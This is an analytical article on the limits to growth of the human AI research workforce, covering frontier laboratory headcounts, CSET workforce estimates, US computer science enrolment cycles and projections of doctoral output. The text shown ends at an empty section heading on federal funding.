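# Limits on the growth of the human AI research workforce

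## What the research workforce is and how fast it has been growing

The AI research workforce consists of the people who design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI systems. It includes research engineers, who write and maintain the code for these experiments, but not salespeople, lawyers or the many programmers who build products on top of finished models. Some researchers work in universities and public institutes, while others work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The field has grown quickly, and the frontier laboratories have grown faster. Economists who model AI progress treat these researchers as one of its main inputs, along with computing power and, increasingly, AI systems themselves, so it matters how long the workforce can keep growing at this pace.

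Nobody has an exact count of the AI research workforce. Official labour statistics do not cleanly separate AI work from other work, as CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in April 2026. Analysts instead use company headcounts, job postings, skills listed on online profiles, and the names on research papers as proxies, which grow at very different rates.

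### Inflow, exits and the growth rate

The workforce is a stock, a number of people at one date. Two flows change it. Over a year some people join (the inflow), and some share of those already there retire, change field or die (the exit rate). The growth rate follows directly:

growth rate = inflow ÷ stock − exit rate

If a workforce of 100 researchers gains 20 entrants a year and loses 5% of its members a year, its growth rate falls every year. In the first year 20 people arrive and 5 leave, so the workforce grows by 15%, to 115. In the second year 20 people join this larger group and almost 6 leave, so growth drops to 12.4%. In the third year it is 10.5%. After ten years the workforce is about 220 and grows by 4% a year; after twenty it is about 292 and grows by less than 2%. It approaches a limit of 400, where the 5% who leave each year would equal the 20 who enter.

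Growth ended in this example even though the same number of people joined every year. To keep growing at 15%, the field would have needed 23 entrants in the second year, 26 in the third and about 81 a year after a decade. Steady exponential growth in the workforce requires steady exponential growth in the number of entrants, which is much harder for universities, employers and visa offices to deliver than a large intake.

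The exit rate hardly matters while growth is fast. With a 5% exit rate, a workforce that doubles every year needs about 105 newcomers for every 100 people already there, and changing the exit rate by a few points makes little difference. More than half of the people in the field at the end of such a year have been in it for less than twelve months. Once growth slows, the exit rate limits how large the workforce can get. In the example, the stock would stop at 200 if the exit rate were 10% instead of 5%. If the inflow rises only as fast as the population, the stock ends up growing at that rate too. Below, "levelling-off" means such a fall in the growth rate towards that of the population, which does not require the number of researchers to shrink.

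### Headcounts at the frontier laboratories

The best-documented series are for the laboratories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects staff counts in its *AI companies* database from company disclosures, executives' statements and press reports, and aims to count full-time permanent staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI for growth in total staff of around 2–3x a year at frontier laboratories over 2023–2025. It cites the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024 from Whitfill and Wu (2025), who built a panel of four laboratories for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

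Individual reports mostly fit that range. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission has firmer numbers, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports. *Anthropic Aktie*, on a German investor site, puts the increase over the latest year at about 170%. The recent figures for OpenAI are less firm. StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026* gives about 4,500 staff before that year's hiring drive.

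| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | | IBTimes UK |
| September 2025 | about 1,960 (arithmetic) | | *Anthropic Aktie* |
| Early 2026 | | about 4,500 | StartupTalky |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | | IBTimes UK |

Anthropic's staff thus grew by a factor of about 3.5 in 2023, 3.1 in 2024 and 2.7 a year since then. The growth rate has fallen while the yearly net addition has risen from roughly 200 people to more than 3,000, an example of the arithmetic in the previous section. OpenAI, which started larger, grew by a factor of roughly 2.1 a year between late 2023 and early 2026. It planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

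These figures count all staff, not only researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that total headcount does not necessarily map to researcher headcount, and they ask the laboratories to publish staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. Semafor links OpenAI's hiring plan to a push to sell to businesses, so many of the new staff may not do research. A rough estimate of the gap is possible for Anthropic, using a study the company published, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports from that study that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over a year. Their number still rose, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Applied to a headcount that grew about 2.7-fold, the falling share implies that technical staff grew only slightly less, about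 2.5-fold. But "technical" includes engineers who build products as well as people who do research, and the split between the two is still unknown.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's figure for Google covers its main AI division, while its figure for OpenAI includes support roles that Google may place outside that division. A reorganisation can also change the numbers without anyone new entering the field, as when Google merged its two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, into a division larger than either.

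A laboratory may also choose to hire slowly, so slower growth at one laboratory is, by itself, weak evidence that researchers are running out. Contrary Research, an investment-research publisher, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2024 that "Talent density beats talent mass", after the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and then deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality. More recently, Anthropic has given its own use of its AI model, Claude, as another reason for lean teams. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports from the company's amended filing that headcount rose a little over fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026 while quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, a gap that Anthropic attributes partly to this use.

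### Counts of the wider field

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, CSET, June 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to measure that workforce across the United States. It defines AI development jobs as roles that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This includes a project manager on a team that builds a model, but not a cloud database administrator. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a text classifier on job postings that experts and automated rules had labelled, then ran it on all US postings in a commercial dataset from January 2010 to February 2026. It classified about 1.6 million postings as AI development jobs, including 331,445 from 2025. These made up 0.8% of all postings in 2025, compared with 0.3% over the whole period.

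Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI development workers from job postings, assuming that AI development jobs make up the same share of an occupation's postings as of its existing jobs. Applying these shares to employment in each occupation, they estimated that there were about 519,000 workers in March 2026. They note that nobody has tested the assumption directly for AI roles. If AI jobs make up a larger share of new openings than of existing jobs, which seems likely in a boom, the method overstates the number of workers.

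Estimates of the AI workforce depend heavily on how it is defined. CSET's previous method counted everyone in any occupation that plays some part in AI development, which would put today's AI workforce at nearly 28 million. An earlier CSET study using this method found that demand for AI workers grew in step with demand for all US workers between 2015 and 2019. A count that broad will mostly track the labour market, whatever happens in AI research.

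The new estimate covers a single date, so it yields no growth rate for the workforce. Job postings cover a period of time, but they measure employers' demand for new people, including replacements for those who leave, so they are a better measure of hiring than of the workforce's size. CSET cautions that they can mislead even about hiring, because employers fill some jobs without posting them and post "ghost jobs" that they do not mean to fill, and the text of an advertisement may come from a template. In 2023 AI development postings fell, both in number and as a share of all postings, while OpenAI's staff doubled and Anthropic's more than tripled. The laboratories were then far too small to move a national total, so neither trend was a reliable guide to the direction of the other. Postings from the laboratories themselves may prove more useful. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes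 a daily archive of openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, from which it should be possible to separate research jobs from commercial ones.

A broad count by the property-services firm CBRE puts the number of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The figure is based on what LinkedIn members enter in their own profiles, according to The State of AI, a site that reviewed the method. An accountant who adds a machine-learning course to her profile could raise the count without changing jobs, and people have had good reason lately to make such additions. The 45% therefore probably overstates growth in the number of people who build AI systems, and it is an even weaker guide to growth in the number of researchers.

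Counts of authors on AI papers include some people outside the research workforce and miss others within it. They include a master's student who publishes once and goes into banking, but miss an engineer at a laboratory that keeps its methods secret. If companies publish less as they compete harder, author counts can flatten while the workforce grows.

There is no direct measurement of how fast the research workforce itself is growing. Good evidence shows that total staff at a handful of AI laboratories has grown 2–3x a year. For the field as a whole, a reasonable guess is growth of some tens of per cent a year, but this is based on one weak source, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

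### Hiring from the field and adding to it

A laboratory can double in size by hiring people who already do AI research elsewhere, but this does not make the field any larger. Anthropic began this way. According to Contrary Research, Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and 14 other researchers from there eventually followed him. These moves took Anthropic from nothing to 15 people without adding anyone to the field.

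Migration between countries also changes national totals of AI workers without changing the global total. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) maps this migration from April 2024 to September 2025. Redistribution can still speed up research, for instance if new employers give people more computing power, but it cannot continue indefinitely.

AI laboratories can keep growing very fast for a while because they are small relative to the pool of workers they can hire from. Anthropic's 5,300 employees equal about 1% of CSET's figure of 519,000, and far from all of those employees develop AI. But if a company of that size kept growing at 2.7x a year, it would pass 519,000 in less than five years. Long before then, it would have to recruit from outside the field or slow down.

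AI labs seem to rely on people who are already trained. Financial Express, citing the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and that their share of the technical departments has dropped from 21% to 14% since early 2025. Experienced hires may come from physics or ordinary software engineering and be new to AI research. But when a company hires fewer beginners, it leaves more of the training to others. If every large employer does the same, the supply of new researchers depends on institutions that the labs do not run.

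Universities produce bachelor's graduates in computer science and related subjects, some of whom go straight into research engineering, and doctoral programmes train a smaller group for longer. Others enter without a doctorate through residencies, fellowships and work on open projects. High pay attracts mathematicians, physicists and software engineers from neighbouring fields and keeps people who might have left. Immigration adds to one country's workforce, usually by reducing another's, although a researcher who could not have worked in the field at home adds to the world total as well. Governments try to expand all of these routes with scholarships, institutes and special visas. Each route has its own delays and its own limit. Most careers in the field begin with the undergraduate route.

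## Undergraduate computer science and its booms and busts

The number of bachelor's degrees in computing awarded each year in the United States has grown from 89 in 1966, when counts begin, to more than 100,000, in surges separated by two deep falls. The figures below for 1986 to 2015 come from the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018), an expert committee's report on crowded computing departments. The last figure comes from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects enrolment records from colleges and may count slightly differently.

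| Year | Bachelor's degrees in computing | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 (peak) | 42,195 | |
| 1994 (trough) | 24,553 | −42% |
| 2003 (peak) | 57,926 | +136% |
| 2009 (trough) | 38,496 | −34% |
| 2015 | 60,309 | +57% |
| 2023 | 112,720 | +87% |

Growth from the 1986 peak to 2023 averaged 2.7% a year. Even during the boom after 2009, it averaged only about 8% a year, far slower than the frontier laboratories have grown.

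### Rationed places in the 1980s

Personal computers and well-paid jobs drew students into computing from the late 1970s. Degrees nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, then fell by 42%. The figure for the rise comes from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, as reported in *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (Schaffhauser, 2008).

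Roberts (2016), in *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science*, argues that the 1980s downturn in undergraduate computer science happened because universities ran out of teachers, rather than because students lost interest. Eric Roberts, a Stanford computer scientist who chaired the department at Wellesley College during those years, describes a "capacity collapse" in the chapter *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* The number of PhD-level computer science faculty in the United States rose only from 805 to 837 between 1975 and 1979, while student demand grew by 15–20% a year. American and Canadian universities awarded 248 doctorates in the subject in 1979. Fewer than 100 of those graduates chose academic careers, and they had more than 650 openings to choose from.

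Universities tried to relieve the shortage of computer science faculty by raising teaching loads and retraining professors from mathematics, physics and other subjects. Heavier loads made academic jobs less attractive, as Kent Curtis of the National Science Foundation warned in 1982, and so worsened the shortage. From about 1984 most departments restricted entry to the major. Berkeley admitted only students with a perfect 4.0 grade average.

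Roberts concludes that the fall had "nothing at all to do with student interest", which probably goes too far. The National Academies compared degree counts with a long-running national survey that asks new college students what they intend to study. The two had similar peaks and valleys, with intentions peaking three to five years before degrees. Degrees peaked in 1986, so interest would have peaked roughly between 1981 and 1983, before most departments began turning students away. Computing's new reputation as unwelcoming may have deepened the later decline in interest, but some of the fall still seems to have come from weaker student demand. The committee behind the 2018 report did not reach consensus on how far economic conditions had determined the past cycles. Rationing was a large cause in the 1980s, but nobody has measured its share.

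### The dot-com crash

The second fall has a clearer cause, the collapse of the technology industry. Commercial use of the web had set off a new rush in the mid-1990s, and the number of graduates rose by an average of 15% a year from 1997 to 2003. Departments again struggled to find teachers. *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* reports that they filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts in 1997–98. Roberts, who wrote it, expected a second round of rationing, but the industry collapsed before that happened. The NASDAQ share index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

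Applications, which measure student demand regardless of how many places there are, fell at once. Applications to Carnegie Mellon's computer science programme fell 28%, from 3,229 in 2001 to 2,328 in 2002, according to Education Week (2002). At California Polytechnic in San Luis Obispo they fell 24%. The number of degrees awarded held up until 2003, because students already enrolled finished their courses, and then fell by a third over six years.

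The number of computer science students did not rise substantially until after 2007, even though the industry was hiring at its pre-crash rate by 2004 and computer science graduates had better job prospects than graduates in any other discipline by 2005. Roberts attributes the delay to memories of the crash and a widespread belief that software jobs would soon be automated or move to low-wage countries. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, found in 2006 that the United States had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom.

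### The long rise, 2009 to 2024

The third boom was the longest and largest. At universities that award doctorates in computing, the average department had 192 computer science majors in 2006 and 721 in 2015, compared with 398 at the dot-com peak, according to the National Academies. Pay seems to have mattered less than before. The economist Jennifer Hunt, in *Does the Recent Increase in Computer Science Degrees Reflect Increased Demand?* (2018), a paper for the same committee, found that degrees rose about as fast as in the 1990s. According to the National Academies, she also concluded that at least some of this rise was a response to something other than wages in computing jobs.

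Departments rationed places in this boom too. The University of Maryland limited entry to its major in 2019, requiring new students to pass three introductory courses first. Inside Higher Ed (2023) reported that applications kept rising and that the limits "made no dent in the numbers", with 3,760 students enrolled by then. At Union College, a small liberal arts college, 207 students wanted one of 80 places in an introductory programming course in 2017, which left 127 without a place, compared with 47 four years earlier. These limits slowed the boom, but it continued until 2024. The 2018 committee had written that the growth would have to level off eventually but that it had no strong basis for predicting when.

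### Two models of how students choose

The cobweb model is an old economic explanation for booms and busts in technical professions. Students choose a field based on current pay but graduate about four years later, when their own arrival in the job market has changed the pay. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) applied this model to the US engineering market from 1948 to 1972.

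Suppose there are 100,000 engineers who earn $100,000 each. For every 1,000 extra engineers, the pay that employers offer falls by $1,000. For every $1,000 of extra pay, 500 more people are willing to work as engineers, but they need four years to qualify. A new industry then appears, and employers become willing to pay each engineer $30,000 more, however many engineers there are.

| Time after the new industry appears | Engineers | Pay |
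|---|---|---|
| At once | 100,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 years | 115,000 | $115,000 |
| 8 years | 107,500 | $122,500 |
| 12 years | 111,250 | $118,750 |
| In the long run | 110,000 | $120,000 |

At first nobody new can qualify, so pay jumps to $130,000 and employers complain of a shortage. That pay attracts 15,000 more people, but once they all qualify, employers will pay only $115,000, and people talk of a glut. Fewer students enter, so four years later numbers are too low again. Each swing is half the size of the one before. If $1,000 of extra pay attracted more than 1,000 people, the swings would grow instead.

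According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), the cycle is milder when students anticipate changes in the job market and when employers can find workers who don't need long training. Since 1990, an increase in temporary visas for skilled workers has let US employers add engineers within about a year.

Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis, extended it to 1986 and found that the model tracked engineering enrolment well, and that starting salaries relative to other graduates' pay were among the important variables. In computing, the National Academies found that relative pay rose and fell several years before degrees did. But under the model, a four-year training delay should produce a peak about every eight years, and the peaks in computing degrees came 17 years apart. New technologies and a stock market crash explain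 the timing of these cycles better than the training delay does.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested the rival idea that students forecast their careers sensibly. Their model has four equations, which the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes from an earlier version:

- The pay of new graduates depends on how many engineers there are when they graduate, and on things that shift employers' demand.
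- The number of new entrants depends on the future pay they expect, on the appeal of other careers and on the previous year's entrants.
- This year's engineers are last year's, minus those who left, plus those who joined.
- Expected career prospects are the sum of future earnings, with later years counting for less.

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen estimated a model of engineering enrolment on US data under different assumptions about whether students respond to future pay, past pay, a mix of the two, or only current pay, as in Freeman's cobweb model. The evidence favoured the assumption that students look ahead. In the solved model, first-year students are less likely to enter engineering when many others are already enrolled, because they expect to compete with them for jobs at graduation, whereas students in the cobweb model ignore existing enrolment. Ryoo and Rosen also found that enrolment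 responds strongly to career prospects, but their results imply that the supply of engineers overshoots less than Freeman's model predicts.

Neither model fits the years after the dot-com crash well. Students would have returned to computer science by about 2005 if they had followed current pay and hiring, or if their forecasts had been accurate. Instead they acted on a forecast that was wrong for several years. Ryoo and Rosen studied engineers, whose prospects may have been easier to judge than programmers'. If students do act on forecasts, the length of the present downturn depends largely on what they believe AI will do to programming jobs and whether they are right.

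### The fall since 2025

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments at universities that award doctorates. In a fixed group of 83 departments, new computer science majors fell 12.9%, from 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025. Total enrolment in the major fell 4.1%, to 122,555. The number of degrees awarded rose 12.8%, to a record 32,266, because the students who finished in 2025 had entered about four years earlier.

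The two falls differ because total enrolment includes about four yearly classes. If one of four equal classes shrinks by 12.9%, the total shrinks by about 3.2%. The graduation of larger classes accounts for some of the remaining fall in enrolment. Even if the number of new majors stays at its 2025 level, total enrolment will probably keep falling until those larger classes have left. The CRA's departments still expected to award slightly more degrees in the coming year than they had forecast a year before.

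The Clearinghouse covers a broader range of programmes, which includes information technology, at all kinds of colleges, and its figures show a steeper fall.

| Change from a year earlier | Four-year institutions | Colleges that award mostly two-year degrees but also bachelor's | Two-year colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −3.6% | |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | | |

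Computer science enrollment at four-year institutions fell by almost the same percentage in fall 2025 (8.1%) and the following spring (8.4%). The fall figure comes from a Daily Californian article reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), and the spring figure from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the spring figure with 3.6% for fall, which makes the decline appear to more than double within months. The 3.6% figure, from the Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026), is the smallest decline of fall 2025 and applies only to the middle column.

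The decline in undergraduate computer science enrolment clearly accelerated in autumn 2026, according to preliminary figures in *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (Higher Ed Dive, 2026). The figures are based on responses from 46% of institutions, and the final count is due in January 2027. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports that undergraduate programmes lost 18.4% of their students over two years. As enrolment fell by about 12% in the second year, this implies a fall of about 7% in the first, which fits the table once the different types of college are averaged.

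### Why fewer students choose the subject

Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's research director, thinks that students are reacting to layoffs in technology and to the rise of AI. 

He told NPR that they "see the same news reports" of layoffs as everyone else, in a story carried by KIOS, *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026). They have reason to worry, since unemployment among recent graduates in 2024 was 7% in computer science and 7.8% in computer engineering, among the highest rates of any degree field, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in Higher Ed Dive. Enrolment records do not include students' reasons, so they cannot be used to separate fear of AI from fear of a weak market, and students may not separate the two either. Visa rules explain little at undergraduate level, since international undergraduate numbers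 rose by 3.2% in fall 2025, but they matter a good deal for master's programmes.

Some of the students missing from computer science have probably chosen related degrees. Engineering enrolment grew by more than 6% in autumn 2026. The University of California, San Diego, started an undergraduate major in AI, which drew about one in five applications to its computer science department over two years (TechSpot, 2025). Nearly 80,000 students were taking data science and data analytics in autumn 2025, according to Clearinghouse data cited in *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work* (Fernando, 2026). Students who choose these degrees may not be counted in computer science enrolment but may still go into AI research. Nobody yet knows how many have done so. The 2018 committee had already noted that national statistics had no apparent way to track joint degrees in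 computing and another subject.

Rationing has returned as well, for example at Berkeley. Its computer science programme had 1,029 graduates in 2025, and the department expected 851 in 2026 and about 350 in 2027. In a post quoted by Kashkooli of the Daily Californian, the department's chair, Jelani Nelson, wrote that it had "slashed" enrolments "primarily due to the high cost of instruction". California magazine's *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip* supports his view that demand held up. It reports that applications to Berkeley's computing programmes rose by nearly 25% between 2020 and 2025, despite a slight dip in the last two years, and that only 6% of applicants got in.

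Much of the recent fall in computer science majors across the University of California may reflect the budget of Berkeley's department rather than students abandoning the subject. The system had 12,652 computer science majors in 2025, about 800 fewer than a year earlier. Berkeley's figures imply that its final two classes together shrank by almost 700 students over that year. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may not cover the same students and most other campuses also reported declines.

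Weaker demand is the main cause of the national decline in enrollment, as it was after 2001. Enrollment caps cannot explain it, because two-year colleges, which generally admit anyone who applies, had the steepest drop of any type of institution in spring 2026. At some of the most sought-after departments, the limit is still the number of places.

### What smaller classes mean for research

A student who entered college in autumn 2025 will usually graduate in 2029 and could start work as a research engineer that year. If that student first completes a doctorate of five or six years, they would start research in about 2035. The current decline in enrolment will affect degree totals a little sooner, because some students leave the subject partway through. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, 85.0% of the bachelor's students who began computer science in autumn 2024 were still in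 college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering. The decline can have little effect on the number of new researchers before about 2027.

A bust in computer science degrees may later have little effect on the AI research workforce, because only a small share of graduates go into research. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the 112,720 graduates of 2023 went into AI research, or about 2,250 people. If classes shrank by 18.4%, employers could hire the same number by taking 2.45% of graduates. Even a repeat of the 42% fall of the 1980s, starting from the 2023 total, would leave about 65,000 graduates a year, more than at the dot-com peak. Employers can also hire people without computing degrees. Among graduates aged 23 to 39 who worked in computing jobs between 2009 and 2014, only 37% had a degree in a computing field, according to the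 National Academies.

The effect on research also depends on which students are missing. Students who leave because programming no longer promises a safe salary may have been less likely than others to go into research, though there is no direct evidence on this. An enrollment cap at a leading research university turns away people with strong records who wanted to study the subject, so losing one place there may harm the field more than losing several elsewhere.

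For long-run growth, the rate at which the share of computing graduates going into AI research must rise matters more than the size of any one class. If degrees keep growing at their long-run rate of 2.7% a year and the number of new AI researchers grows at 15%, that share would have to double about every six years. Starting from 2%, it would reach half of all computing graduates after 28 years. If the number of new researchers doubled every year, it would reach half in less than five. The supply of graduates could therefore support moderate growth for decades, but growth at the pace of the frontier laboratories for only a few years.

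A recovery in student interest would not by itself restore places. In 2025, departments in the Computing Research Association's fixed group lost tenure-track staff at every rank, including 6.6% of assistant professors, and 90% of responding departments reported at least one departure. Departments expect to hire more assistant professors next year, but most candidates for those posts are new doctoral graduates, whom the laboratories also want to hire. If departments cannot fill the posts, a new rush of students could face the same shortage of teachers as in 1984.

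## How many doctorates universities can produce

Universities in the United States awarded more than 3,900 doctorates in computing in 2023, about 52% more than ten years earlier, according to *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee. The number grew by a little over 4% a year, faster than the long-run growth of bachelor's degrees but far slower than hiring at the frontier laboratories. The count includes fields such as computational biology and data science. Computer science alone had 2,540 new doctorates in 2023, according to the AI Index's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

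Doctorates have not followed the booms and busts in bachelor's degrees. They stayed near 1,000 a year from 1997 to 2003, through the dot-com boom, then rose to almost 2,200 by 2008, while bachelor's degrees fell by a third. The National Academies committee gives likely reasons for the rise: new federal money for research in cybersecurity and information technology, new fellowships, more students from abroad, and a weak job market that drove graduates back to university. Growth over those five years averaged about 17% a year, so universities can expand doctoral training quickly when they have money and willing students.

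### Which limit binds

Once admitted, a doctoral student needs a professor to supervise the research, funding from a grant, fellowship or teaching job, and, in AI, usually computing power. The number of doctorates that universities can produce therefore depends on the number of applicants, the supply of supervisors, funding and computing power, and how long each student takes to finish.

Doctoral programs in computing have plenty of applicants. *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the Computing Research Association's 2025 Taulbee Survey, tracks applications to a fixed group of departments. Between 2022 and 2025, applications from abroad rose from 15,469 to 29,071 and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419, a combined increase of 78%. All the departments that responded in 2025 received about 47,000 applications in total, made about 6,000 offers, or about one for every eight applications, and enrolled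 3,140 new students. The application counts overstate the number of applicants because someone who applies to ten departments is counted ten times, and some of the increase may come from people sending more applications each.

The National Academies committee found no shortage of qualified applicants and concluded that programmes would admit more students if they had the funding and the professors to train them. This is less true of less famous universities, which may have empty places because many students apply only to the best-known programmes. In 2017 the top fifth of programmes by prestige had about half of all grant-funded graduate students in computing.

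Computing power probably limits what students can study more than it limits how many a department admits, since a student without a large cluster can still work on theory or small models. Admitting more students would increase the number of doctorates only years later. In computer and information sciences, the median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate was 7 years in 2023, including any time spent on a master's degree.

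Of the two remaining limits, money seems to restrict universities before the number of supervisors does. The number of tenure-track professors fell by 4.7% between 2024 and 2025 in the 89 departments that the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* follows (calculated from its figures for each rank). The number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in the same year, in a slightly different group of departments. If a shortage of supervisors had caused the whole fall in new students, the two percentages should have been closer.

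### Record output and a smaller intake

The Taulbee Survey is voluntary. In the 2025 round, 141 (62%) of the 226 departments and schools that the Computing Research Association invited took part. The response rate rose from 50% in 2024 only because the association sent fewer invitations, while the number of replies fell from 157. Larger and more research-intensive departments may answer more regularly than others, so a change in who answers can look like a trend. To avoid this problem, the association now bases its doctoral trends on 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Very large departments make up a greater share of this group than of the full sample, so its trends reflect the leading universities better than the rest.

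| Computer science doctorates, 63 departments | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New students | about 1,230 | 1,714 | about 1,700 | 1,446 |
| All doctoral students | 8,059 | | about 9,580 | 10,056 |
| Doctorates awarded | 897 | | 1,164 | 1,351 |

(The figures marked "about" are arithmetic from the percentage changes that the Computing Research Association reports.)

Doctorates reached a record in 2025, up 16.1% in a year and 50.6% since 2020, while the number of new doctoral students fell 15%. As with bachelor's degrees, awards lag behind intake, in this case by five or more years. The Computing Research Association found the same pattern in a wider comparison of all departments that answered its survey in both 2024 and 2025, with 12.8% fewer new doctoral students and 14.4% more doctorates. Total doctoral enrolment fell by 2.2% in these departments but rose by 5% in the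 fixed group. The wider comparison includes fields beyond computer science, which may explain the difference, but enrolment outside the largest departments may also have started to shrink.

The association attributes the record to the large intakes of 2020 to 2022 and suggests that output may now be at or near its peak, but this timing looks too early. Most students who entered in autumn 2021, the largest intake, had probably not finished by the summer of 2025, after only four years. The autumn 2020 intake was smaller than the number of doctorates awarded in 2025, so many of the 2025 graduates must have started before autumn 2020. Some of them had probably finished late because of the pandemic. More than half of the people who earned doctorates in 2022, across all fields, said it had delayed them.

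If most students take five to seven years, the 2021 entrants will graduate mainly between 2026 and 2028. The table below projects graduations in later years from the size of each intake. The completion rates are assumptions, and the last row also assumes that the number of new students falls by another 15% in 2026, as doctoral admissions across all fields did at a group of large research universities.

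| Entered in autumn | New students | Mostly graduate in | Doctorates if 80% finish | Doctorates if 90% finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,714 | 2026–2028 | 1,370 | 1,540 |
| 2024 | about 1,700 | 2029–2031 | 1,360 | 1,530 |
| 2025 | 1,446 | 2030–2032 | 1,160 | 1,300 |
| 2026 (assumed) | 1,230 | 2031–2033 | 980 | 1,110 |

On these assumptions, the yearly number of doctorates stays at or somewhat above the 2025 level until about 2029 and then declines. The large 2024 intake would still raise the total in 2030 and 2031. By about 2032, output could be 20–25% below the 2025 record, though still above that of 2020. Even if all the 2025 entrants finished, they would earn only 7% more doctorates than universities awarded in 2025. Departments expect no immediate fall. The 86 that gave a forecast expected to award about 23 doctorates each in the coming year, compared with about 20 each among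 the 109 that reported awards for 2025. However, the departments that make forecasts may be larger.

The decline would be small compared with the swings in bachelor's degrees. Nearly all the students who will graduate before 2031 have already enrolled, which matters more for the growth of the research workforce than the decline does. A government or company that decided today to double the number of doctoral places could not raise the number of graduates much before 2032.

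### How many of the new doctorates are in AI

More new computing doctoral graduates specialize in AI and machine learning than in any other area. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses earlier rounds of the Taulbee Survey, counts 442 new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024, up 22% from 362 in 2022.

Departments that answered the survey in both 2024 and 2025 awarded 1,790 computing doctorates in 2024, and the 442 AI graduates equal about a quarter of that. The two counts cover different groups. The 442 leaves out graduates whose jobs the department did not know (28% of the US total in 2025), while the 1,790 leaves out departments that answered only in 2024. The true share of AI is probably between a fifth and a third. The survey also counts some neighbouring fields, such as robotics and computer vision,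 separately, and graduates in those fields often do AI research too.

Almost all the growth in new AI doctorates since 2022 went to universities. New AI doctorates taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while those going into industry rose only from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against the common view that companies are draining universities of AI experts. The shift toward academia may not have lasted. In computing as a whole, industry's share of new doctorates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024 before rising to 61.4% in 2025, while the academic share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

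Anthropic added at least 3,000 people in its latest year, more than ten times the 288 new AI doctoral graduates known to have entered industry in 2024. Even allowing for staff who do not do research and for graduates whose jobs are unknown, the laboratories cannot have grown this fast by hiring only new AI doctoral graduates.

It is unclear whether there are too few doctorates. The National Academies committee judged that supply was largely keeping pace with demand for research posts at leading universities and in industry. It saw the clearest shortages in teaching-focused universities and national security work. It also warned that expanding too quickly could lead to overproduction, longer stays in temporary postdoctoral jobs and lower pay. There is little sign of this so far. Of the 1,515 people who earned US computing doctorates in 2025 and whose status is known, 11 were unemployed.

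### Federal money since 2025

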